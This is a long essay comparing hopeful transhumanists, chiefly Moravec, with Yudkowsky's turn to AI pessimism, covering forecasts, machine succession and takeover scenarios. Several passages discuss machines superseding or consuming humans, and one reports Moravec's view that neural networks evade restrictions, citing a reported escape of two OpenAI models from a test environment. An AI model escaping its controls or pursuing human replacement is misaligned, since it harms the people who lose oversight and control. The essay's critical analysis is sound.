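# Transhumanists who stayed hopeful about advanced AI: Moravec, Kurzweil, Goertzel and Pearce compared with Yudkowsky

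## The people, the shared starting point and three kinds of hope

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, so that they can live far longer, think better, suffer less and perhaps leave the body behind. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the present movement took shape in the late 1980s and 1990s, in California and on internet mailing lists. Many of its members expected machines to overtake human intelligence within their lifetimes, and a good number were eager for it to happen.

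In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky was an impatient transhumanist who argued that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would be moral without anyone making it so. By about 2003 he had concluded that such a machine would, by default, wipe out humanity. Four other transhumanists did not reach that conclusion: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI builder Ben Goertzel and the philosopher David Pearce.

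None of the four claimed that AI carries no risk. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Platt told Moravec that his future of robot-run corporations looked unstable, and Moravec agreed. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, granted that in the worst case advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kurzweil has written at length about the dangers of the technologies he promotes. Pearce differs from the other three because he doubts that digital machines can be full minds at all. A machine without conscious experience could still do a great deal of harm, but it could hardly be humanity's successor.

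### Lists, conferences and the singularity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped build the movement, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The institute ran conferences, but its mailing list may have been more important. In *Re: Nextropians*, More dated the start of the list to 1991 or 1992 and assured a horrified Yudkowsky that nobody had thrown the old messages away. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now contains about 256,000 messages from twenty years. Bostrom concedes that their quality varied, "putting it mildly", but he thinks the best threads were well ahead of anything in print.

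The early Extropians leaned libertarian. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, explained that extropianism included a belief in something like anarcho-capitalism, so every extropian was a transhumanist but not the other way round. He also mentioned that he would meet Pearce that Sunday to plan a British association. Early the next year they founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they meant to be politically broader and more respectable to academics. The first issue of its journal featured a paper by Moravec. Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*, advertised the issue with a prediction that hardware to match the human brain would reach cheap machines in the 2020s. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not bothered to answer the obvious objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed, and said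 that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them.

The transhumanist community was small. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, a collection of its programmes, lists Moravec as keynote speaker at the first conference, in 1994, with a talk on "The Age of Robots", and Kurzweil as keynote speaker in 2001. Yudkowsky sat on a panel at the 2001 meeting about "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The meeting's sponsors included Kurzweil's website and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded the year before.

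Most of these people shared a wish not to die and an interest in the technological singularity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond a certain point. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every human at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

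Vinge joined a two-week argument about this on the Extropians list in September 1998. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes two from Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

Not all transhumanists believed in the singularity, and those who did could mean quite different things by it. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained to Goertzel that Kurzweil used the word for ordinary technological progress, which would continue along the same curve after machines surpassed us. As evidence, he reported that Kurzweil expected superhuman AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Yudkowsky was criticizing Kurzweil, so his account may be biased. Still, the difference is real and matters because anyone who expects a smooth curve also expects time to adjust.

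### Five people

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and wrote *Mind Children* (1988), which treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Transhumanists read him early. For example, the list member who wrote *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)* in 1999 had read *Mind Children* before he came across the Extropians and Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1997.

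Kurzweil became known first as an inventor and then as a forecaster, with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Yudkowsky watched him debate Vinge, and by 2010 Kurzweil was an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

Goertzel has spent his career trying to build general AI, through the companies Webmind and Novamente and the open-source project OpenCog. He responded to Kurzweil's 2005 book with an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and Proulx (2007) summarised that article. For a time he held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though he says he directed only OpenCog there.

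Pearce is a British utilitarian whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for using drugs and genetic engineering to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. He was closest to Bostrom, whose home page was on Pearce's web domain in 1997. His index of links, *Intelligence Explosions and Technological Singularities*, also lists Moravec, Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky's institute.

Yudkowsky never attended college. He joked that three books, read in the correct order, would turn any reader into a singularity fanatic like himself (Yudkowsky, 1998). When a list member remarked that Moravec kept pushing back his date for human-level robots, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC* (2000) that it all balanced out, because he had moved his own date from 2030 to 2020 to 2010.

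Outsiders easily confused these thinkers. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that a 2008 interview went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake is understandable, because they agree on a lot and none of them opposes technology. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, thought he and Goertzel shared: involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, merging with technology can enhance people, and humanity is on a risky course. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembers sharing a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, and quotes Goertzel's response to Yudkowsky's latest book. In that response, Goertzel uses Moravec's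 phrase to call the machines that people will actually build "our 'mind children'".

### The vocabulary

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a human. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, whereas an AGI could learn chess, bookkeeping and a newly invented game. A superintelligence would be better than any living person at physics, negotiation and programming. Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* for expecting one within the first third of the twenty-first century.

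A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from the first of these to the second, leaving little time to correct mistakes. For example, a program might write code about as well as its makers on Monday, spend the week rewriting itself, and by Sunday be so capable that nobody can switch it off. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall thought this unlikely. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he wrote that the first human-level AI scientist would merely add one more scientist to a field that already had many, and that a decade would probably separate the first self-improving general AIs from machines significantly more capable than people. Goertzel at first held a similar view. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel imagined an AI growing slowly inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade Goertzel at least to overdesign for a fast takeoff.

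Uploading means copying a mind into a computer. Bostrom breaks it into three steps: scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. In the version Moravec described to Platt, a robot surgeon peels away a patient's brain layer by layer, simulating each layer as it goes, until the skull is empty and the patient, who has never lost consciousness, is running on a machine. Transhumanists disagree about whether that patient has survived or has died and left a good copy.

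The orthogonality thesis, a term from philosophy, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superhuman engineer might, for example, care only about the number of paperclips in existence. If the thesis is true, such an engineer is possible, but not necessarily likely.

Motivational internalism is the claim that anyone who truly grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. If someone says, "Yes, I see that torturing him is wrong, but that gives me no reason to stop," the internalist answers that this person has not really seen that it is wrong. Internalism gives a reason to expect an intelligent machine to be good, but only if there are moral truths, the machine finds them, and the resulting motive is strong enough to outweigh its other motives. An internalist who doubts that there are any moral truths could therefore still fear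 AI.

### Three attitudes

"Optimist" is a poor label for these men because it covers at least three different attitudes.

Benevolence by default is the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good without special effort to make it so. The young Yudkowsky held this view outright, and Hall comes close. Hall points out that criminality correlates with low IQ among humans, that lying and stealing benefit people only in the short run, and that a smarter creature is more likely to notice this. This is weak evidence about machines, because clever and stupid humans share one evolved psychology, including fear of punishment, and an AI need not have any of it. Hall partly concedes this when he warns in the same chapter that an AI built without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath".

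A second attitude is that people can make AI benevolent with ordinary care, the testing and correcting that scientists and parents already do. Goertzel wants to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and only then decide whether to go further. He doesn't count on AI being benevolent by default. He thinks great intelligence may bring a sense of connectedness that discourages squashing other beings, but says he is no more certain of that than of the opposite.

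Another kind of hope is acceptance of replacement, the view that it would not be a catastrophe if machine minds took humanity's place. Moravec is the clear example. The Futurist (1999) quotes him describing intelligent machines as "children of our minds" and reports that he finds it natural for them to surpass us.

A person can hold any one of these hopes without the others. Goertzel trusts in ordinary care, but he wants the old-fashioned human race to continue for as long as people wish to belong to it. Hall expects wiser machines and expects them to keep trading with us, because even a far more productive partner gains from exchange. Moravec accepts replacement but insists that writing the laws for robot corporations will be the most important thing humanity ever does, which suggests that he doesn't take the robots' goodness for granted. One could even expect the machines to be unkind to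 us and still judge their civilisation worth the harm.

The distinction matters because different objections affect the three kinds of hope. If the orthogonality thesis is true, advanced AI isn't guaranteed to be benevolent by default, but a careful builder may still make a decent machine. A hard takeoff is a much greater threat to the hope that ordinary care will be enough, because studying an early, childlike AI is pointless if it matures within days. Accepting that machines will replace us is partly a value judgement, so facts about machines can't settle it alone, but they can weaken the case for it. Moravec expects heirs who share our goals and values, and he might feel differently about machines that turned the galaxy into paperclips.

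### Three questions

Much of the disagreement stems from the men's different answers to three questions. The first is what intelligence is. Yudkowsky came to think of it as an optimisation process, his term for anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. On that account, intelligence does not inherently favour kind outcomes over cruel ones. Pearce thinks intelligence includes understanding conscious experience, including that of other beings. In his view, a machine that cannot know what pain is like therefore lacks part of intelligence, however well it plans.

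Values might come from reason, as the internalist hopes, or from evolution, upbringing, or a designer who writes them in. In Moravec's account, robots learn their values from us. Goertzel thinks that people pass on values mostly by living alongside the learner, since much of what we value is too fuzzy to write down. The later Yudkowsky trusts deliberate design to produce what he calls Friendly AI, a machine built to be benevolent and to stay so as it improves itself.

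Finally, the four hopeful writers differ on what would be lost if other minds succeeded humans. Moravec thinks not very much would be lost, provided the successors carry on what we started. Kurzweil would dispute the word "succeeded", because he expects people to join their brains to AI, which would leave no separate species to succeed them. For Pearce, the answer depends entirely on consciousness. If digital machines have no unified experience, a civilisation of them would contain nobody for whom anything went well or badly. Goertzel is concerned about consent. He would like to become a "transhuman superbeing" and would offer everyone else the chance, but he would not want anyone forced.

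## 1988–1999: Hans Moravec welcomes robots as humanity's heirs

Moravec formed his views about humanity's heirs while trying to build a robot that could cross a room. He told Platt that he spent most of the 1970s on this, and that by 1979 his robot reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to cover 90 feet. Vision was the main source of delay. His robots would stop for up to fifteen minutes every metre to process camera images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language account of a recent *New York* magazine profile. Moravec thought that AI lacked computing power, while many older researchers, including his doctoral supervisor John McCarthy, thought that it lacked the right program. Moravec set out to calculate how much computing power it needed.

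### The forecast

He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. The retina detects edges and movement, as computer vision programs do, so he could use those programs to estimate how fast a computer must run to match it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated a billion computations per second, the speed of an average supercomputer at the time. Scaling up to the whole brain, he estimated ten trillion computations per second, or ten thousand such supercomputers.

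A personal computer of 1994 was about a million times too slow to match a human brain. Calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so two such improvements would close the gap in about forty years. Moravec allowed some margin and predicted less than fifty. His extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain was uncertain, because nobody knew whether the rest of the brain computes the way the retina does. But even if the brain needed a hundred times more computing than he thought, the date would slip by only about thirteen years at the same rate of growth.

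Moravec had misjudged the timing before. In the 1970s he thought that an array of cheap microcomputers might match a human by the mid-1980s, and around 1978 he decided that it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. He then collected a hundred data points on past machines, and in *Mind Children* he projected that computer hardware would match the brain in 2028. He came to prefer 2040 for robots that could think like people, and in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) he expected them to surpass us by 2050.

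The robots would also need software, and Moravec thought engineers would develop it by retracing the evolution of animals. In 1994 his university had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an ordinary person. He thought this was because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and we do it badly. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. It led him to expect four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade.

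| Period | Million instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

If a cramped kitchen causes a robot to fail at a task, the reptile-level machine repeats its mistake until its owner buys different software. The mammal-level machine finds a way after several false starts, and the primate-level machine tries the job in simulation first. If told that the water is running in the bathtub, the human-level machine works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It will also accept broader instructions, and one of Moravec's examples is "make a smarter robot".

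Moravec's forecast about computing power has aged well. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern calls his 1988 prediction of about ten trillion operations per second for a thousand dollars by the 2030s remarkably accurate. The order of events he expected has not held up, since language models now write and reason well while robots are still clumsy. These models came out of neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton worked on a few metres from Moravec's office in the 1980s. Infobae reports that Moravec considered the work a dead end.

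### From genes to machines

In the scenario Moravec described to Platt, robots take over without anyone deciding that they should. A family buys a house-cleaning robot, then upgrades to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious and has the family's interests at heart, and finally to one that is also very clever. Meanwhile, companies automate their assembly lines, then bookkeeping and product design, and eventually management. By about 2040, robots do every job at least as well as people.

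Moravec described this as giving people a choice. Moments earlier in the same interview, he had said that progress is "inflicted on people", much as evolution is, and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. These can both be true. A family can choose whether to buy the robot, and a company can choose to keep its human managers even if it then loses to a rival that doesn't, but nobody gets to vote on the combined effect of these choices.

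In *Mind Children*, Moravec presented the economic story as part of a biological one. He argued that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that we store it in our nervous systems, our libraries and increasingly our computers. Culture changes much faster than genes do, but so far it has needed human bodies to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover, and described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A critical essay in The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, opens with the passage and is subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct".

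Whether the takeover seems like a promise or a threat depends on what one thinks humanity is. If humanity is a biological species, the takeover ends it. Moravec identified much more with human culture than with the species. He complained that genes usually survive a person's death, reshuffled in children and relatives, while "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". On that view, biology had never been very good for people, and leaving it behind could rescue them.

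### Identity as a pattern

His theory of personal identity fits this view. In *Mind Children* he defended "pattern identity", the idea that a person is the pattern and process going on in a human body, against "body identity", the idea that a person is the particular stuff that makes up that body. If the process is preserved, he wrote, so is the person, and the rest is "mere jelly".

Moravec came up with the argument for this as a schoolboy. When another student maintained that no machine could ever be truly human, he suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. Replacing a single neuron surely wouldn't end the person, and no later replacement seems more fatal than the first, so the person should still be there after the last one, running entirely on artificial parts. The robot surgeon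 that peels away a brain while simulating it performs a faster version of the same procedure.

The argument is good but not decisive. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change seems to matter, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. The argument also assumes that a replacement part that passes on the same signals preserves everything that matters, including whatever makes the patient conscious, which sceptics about machine consciousness deny.

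Copying raises another problem. If I am a pattern, two machines running my pattern have an equal claim to be me, and it is hard to say what I should hope for when one is about to be switched off. This seems not to have bothered Moravec. In the 1994 talk, he suggested that voters might let an emigrant to space leave behind one copy, modified to prefer staying, while an "emboldened edition" of the same person departed.

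He applied the theory on a very large scale. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, includes an excerpt from the book Moravec was then writing. In the excerpt, a bubble of machine thought expands through space as fast as any warning could travel, turning ordinary matter into computers and recording whatever it absorbs. Moravec estimated that the matter in one human body could in principle store the biospheres of a thousand galaxies. The creatures caught in the bubble continue as simulations and never notice. Nobody in this story has died if pattern identity is right, but otherwise the machines have killed everyone in it.

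Even then, survival depends on the machines choosing to run the simulations. Moravec told Platt that this would take few of their resources, and that they would be interested in us as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. The comparison is less reassuring than he meant it to be, because biologists who study the origins of life have never felt obliged to bring back any particular microbe.

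Moravec's conclusion about robots also does not follow from his theory of identity. A pattern survives only where somebody copies it. If he is right, people who upload themselves, whom he called ex-humans, would survive. But a robot that developed from a house-cleaning program is not a copy of anyone. When he told Platt that the robots "will be a continuation of us", he applied a word that fits uploaded people to machines that are, at most, our heirs.

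### A pension from birth

In his 1999 book, Moravec expected mass unemployment, then a period of great comfort, and only then machines that replace us. He had already worked out the period of comfort in the 1994 talk.

It begins with an economic problem. Robots make everything cheaply but buy nothing frivolous, so money piles up with the owners of industry while everyone else runs out of it. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford. Moravec thought voters would refuse to accept this and would tax the robot companies, paying out the money through Social Security, the American state pension, and lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth. He admitted to Blair that he saw no alternative to redistribution, despite his "free-market reflexes". International rules would also require companies that settled in poor countries to pay taxes to the local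 population.

The pensions would continue only if people kept control of the companies. A company without human managers would have nobody to imprison, but a government could still fine, restrict or dissolve it. Only humans would vote. Most importantly, engineers would write the law into the machines' motives. In Moravec's design, powerful reasoning modules make a robot's plans, but much simpler modules determine its character by scoring possible outcomes as good or bad. He wanted to fill these simpler modules with something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and perhaps with all of corporate law. Such a company would have no desire to cheat, although he expected "creative interpretations" and a period of tuning. Additional clauses would make honest companies act together against any that broke the law, and make companies that grew too large break themselves up.

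The scheme also restricts people. On Earth they may improve their health, looks, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to become something much more powerful must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth in exchange for a severance payment and complete freedom in space.

This plan is more careful than Moravec's reputation suggests. He knew that a machine could obey the letter of a rule and miss its purpose, and that accident or malice could produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. Yet the plan undermines itself, because high taxes on large, dangerous facilities push companies to do their boldest research off the planet. When a parent company fails, its research division is left in space without customers, taxes or supervision, and begins to redesign itself into what Moravec described to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent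 wildlife".

He called these orphaned divisions and the departed ex-humans "Exes", and expected them to develop faster than the "tame economy" on Earth. The law-abiding companies would therefore be guarding the planet against beings that were outgrowing them. He thought the machines in space would eventually want to use the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He claimed only that the taxes and laws would give humans a long retirement.

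### Would the robots keep our values?

Moravec's optimism combines the claim that the machines will share our values with the claim that it would be acceptable for them to replace us. These claims should be assessed separately because he could be wrong about the first and still hold the second.

Moravec expected robots to share our values because, as he told Platt, they will learn everything they know from us, and "their goals and their methods will be imitations ...". He also said they would love us. He explained to Blair that a robot acts in a loving way if it estimates what makes its owner happy and adjusts its behaviour to make the owner happier, and that on observing itself it could truthfully say so. One could add that today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, take in far more of our culture than a house-cleaning robot would have. But a system can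 learn what people value without valuing it too, just as a con man can understand what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

Even if the first robots care about us, Moravec's own account of what happens in space gives little reason to think that their descendants will. He expects each Ex to have a detailed design that it changes often and a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes. Occasionally an accident or long study alters a constitution slightly, or one Ex borrows part of another's. Forethought helps, but he calls Darwinian selection "the final arbiter". Exes with effective constitutions multiply, those with bad ones die out, and an Ex that falls behind will probably become raw material for its neighbours.

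If that is right, values that help their owners grow come to dominate, and the values the robots began with matter less and less. Even a small handicap adds up. If two kinds of Ex start out equally common and equally good at growing, but one gives up one percent of its total size every year to look after humans, the other will be about 150 times larger after five hundred years.

Moravec has an answer to part of this problem. He argues that Exes live for a very long time and can remember billions of others, so a cheat would struggle to find partners. Fighting is also wasteful, since "a third entity can eat the pieces". These are sensible reasons to expect Exes to treat each other decently, but they don't apply to humans, who have little to trade and cannot retaliate. Moravec acknowledges that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" may routinely be eaten.

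The general worry about competition appears in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which Moloch is the god of uncoordinated competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". As he summarises the argument, competition rewards power, so anyone who trades some goodness for power becomes more likely to win. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because the outcome depends on how much of a handicap goodness is and on whether beings smarter than humans could agree to compete less.

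An Ex that ultimately wants humans to flourish could also grow as greedily as its rivals for now, then use the resources it gained to help humans later. Selection would not remove it, because until then it would behave just like a selfish Ex. But this works only if its constitution stays unchanged for an extremely long time, and Moravec expects accidents to alter constitutions. The strategy also does nothing for humans alive during the greedy phase. Moravec may be right that selection decides everything, or that the robots will reliably share our values, but he gives no mechanism that would make both true.

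### Heirs or usurpers

Moravec defended the remaining claim, that it would be acceptable for the machines to supersede us anyway, by comparing them to children. He told Platt that robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before them.

A child can be an heir without sharing its parents' genes, as adopted children do. Moravec, who has stepchildren but no biological children, had reason to know this. Upbringing matters more than genes, because through it the child learns its parents' language and picks up some of their standards, even if it later rejects many of them. Parents also normally want the child's life to go well for the child's own sake, which makes sense only if there is someone whose life it is. How the child comes to inherit matters too, and many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from his victim.

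A machine that people designed and taught can reasonably be called our descendant, and we can reasonably be said to have raised it. For the reasons above, it is doubtful that it would keep any of our standards, and it would be someone only if it were conscious. The comparison with children fails most clearly in how the machines replace us. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines us as aged parents who quietly fade away while the children seek their fortunes. But parents grow old whether or not they have children, while in his scenario humanity is not dying of anything else when the machines arrive to use the planet.

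Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist, attacked Moravec on this point for years. He complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and in a debate he accused Moravec of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. According to Infobae, Moravec answered that no species lasts forever. The comparison with Hitler is unfair, since Moravec wanted to give everybody a pension from birth. But his answer is a poor one, because the fact that everyone dies is no defence to a charge of murder.

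Moravec gave Platt a better answer. Sooner or later, he said, biological humans will face an asteroid, an unstable sun or an incurable disease that they can't survive. Minds that can live in space may be the only way for anything of ours to continue. This is a strong reason to want heirs of some kind, but a much weaker reason to let them have the Earth within a century or two, since the disasters he mentions may be millions of years away.

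Moravec also wanted the machine future because he expected it to be more interesting. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" he asked Platt, and promised "far more interesting stories". Yudkowsky's "Value Is Fragile" (2009) disputes the assumption behind this kind of hope, arguing that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (quoted by Carlsmith). Metamorals are the standards by which we criticise and revise our morals. One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. It would be very intelligent and, by its own standards, successful, but its future would have none of the interesting stories Moravec promised.

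Moravec told Blair that minds in the crowded interior of machine space would compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours, so competition might preserve the capacity for boredom. Diversity also supports his view. If a single mind ran the universe and lacked one crucial value, everything would be lost, but in an ecology of billions of minds, that would happen only if all of them lacked it. Yudkowsky's example shows that some omissions would be ruinous, but not that most would be. But selection acts on the whole ecology at once, so if a taste for stories slows minds down, they will all tend to lose it.

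Human values also change over time. A medieval monk would find much of modern life repugnant, but few of us think this makes our existence a catastrophe. In "Being nicer than Clippy", named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, Carlsmith notes that fears about machines with different values can easily extend to other humans, whose values also differ from ours. Yudkowsky argues in "Value Is Fragile" that change counts as improvement only by some standard, and that the standard we use is human. The monk's descendants reached their views through arguments he might have come to accept, whereas random mutation and selection for growth would change values without any such arguments.

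Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an immensely rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In one scenario, uploaded human minds do the work at first, but competition rewards efficiency, so firms hand more and more of it to specialised modules until no complete minds are left.

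Moravec expected robots to be conscious. His third generation previews its actions in simulation, which he called "a kind of consciousness", and a robot that models feelings in others will apply the same words to itself. This is evidence only about what robots would say, since a machine with the same self-model but no experience would say the same things, as Platt more or less pointed out. Pearce thinks that digital computers can't have unified experience. Moravec's best defence is the neuron-replacement argument, so his beliefs in conscious robots and in survival by copying rest on the same premise. Even if that premise is true, it doesn't rule out Bostrom's scenario. Moravec told Blair that in the late stages it would be hard to say where an individual ends and a community begins, and a system that can dissolve its individuals might also lose its conscious subjects.

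Carlsmith's essay helps to sort these objections by separating two fears that people tend to confuse. One is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs with different values will steer the future. Carlsmith imagines a peaceful, law-abiding group of humans who spend their own money on making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, however pointless it found their hobby. Different values are therefore not enough to make someone an enemy, and this supports Moravec against anyone who finds alien successors horrible simply because they are alien. But Moravec's prediction for the Earth raises the first fear, and people can object to being killed and having their property taken without settling what is ultimately valuable.

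Carlsmith thinks that good people give some weight to what others want, including those who are very different from them and too weak to insist on it. Moravec's future does badly by this standard because the weaker party never has a secure claim on the stronger. While humans control the machines, he sees "few qualms" about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role. Once the machines are stronger, humans get whatever the machines choose to give them.

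In *Mind Children*, Moravec says that evolution is blind, that we have acquired partial sight, and that we should guide evolution towards seeing better. So he did not simply worship whatever wins. Carlsmith criticises admirers of technological competition who come close to that position, and asks whether they would also cheer if a blight of self-replicating goo won. Moravec would not have cheered, but he doesn't explain how anyone could guide evolution once selection has again become the final arbiter.

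### Succession in 2025 and 2026

The best-known scientist to defend a similar view recently is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital minds or augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence operates. He also said that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will acquire the most resources and power. Sutton added that we can choose whether to see these beings as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. His argument for inevitability, like Moravec's boulder, is a prediction about power, and it doesn't settle whether we should welcome the outcome. Our attitude also matters less than Sutton suggests, because taking pride in the machines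 would not make them conscious or make them care about anything we care about.

The investor Peter Thiel is a more ambiguous case. He hesitated when a *New York Times* interviewer asked him whether the human race should endure. But an essay at Tech Policy Press points out that Thiel wants to transform his body and keep it, not be succeeded by software. He said of uploading, "I'd rather have my body." The essay is hostile to this whole family of ideas and calls the wish to do away with biology altogether "digital eugenics".

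Opposition now comes from well outside AI research. In Hedges's 2026 interview *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore, discussing her new book, objects to technology moguls who "talk quite casually about severing" people's ties to one another, to their communities and to the planet. She objects as much to who is making the decision as to the machines. Moravec never had a good answer to that objection, and when Platt asked him about people who don't welcome progress, he said they would get used to it.

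Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades, by Gwern's count, when *New York* published a profile of him by Dan Kagan-Kans in July 2026. Kagan-Kans was the first reporter in years to interview him, according to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*. Moravec has myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, and spends most of the day in a reclining chair in Pennsylvania. He calls himself a spectator and talks to ChatGPT, his "artificial friend", about nuclear energy, spaceships and AI. He thinks his 1988 forecast is more or less on course.

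According to Infobae, Moravec also said that neural networks can already get around restrictions, so restricting them will not work very well. He said they will go their own way, evolving alongside one another and whatever else is around, and humans will have to make way for them. Infobae linked his remarks to an incident shortly before in which two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment. In 1994 Moravec had expected built-in laws to produce "extraordinarily trustworthy entities". He now has much less faith in restrictions, but he still thinks humans should step aside.

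## 1996–2008: Yudkowsky's early belief in a moral superintelligence and his reversal

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky also thought that humans should make way for something better. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". His reason was different from that of Moravec, who expected machines to learn their values from us. Yudkowsky expected them to work out the correct values for themselves, and he thought that if those values had no place for humans, humans would have no legitimate complaint.

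He described how he came to believe this, and how he stopped, in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. The essays are vivid and hard on his younger self, but he wrote them from memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He adds that he can't stand reading his old writing, but much of it survives, so readers can check his memory against it.

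### Why a smarter machine would be a better one

Yudkowsky traces the belief to arguments with his parents. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls that when he questioned Judaism, they told him that experience mattered more than intelligence and that he would understand when he was older. He concluded that people who play down intelligence don't understand it. When someone later told him that being a good person takes wisdom, which is different from intelligence, he heard the same excuse. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and he reasoned that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He therefore believed that a superintelligence must have "supermorality".

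The chimpanzee example shows only that some moral thoughts require a certain amount of intelligence, not that intelligence is enough to make someone moral. The members of a price-fixing cartel understand the prisoner's dilemma very well, and use that understanding to cheat everyone else.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he read one sentence about the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, thought "Yes, he's right," and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He told the story in much the same way ten years later. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), written in November 1996 when he was seventeen, announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

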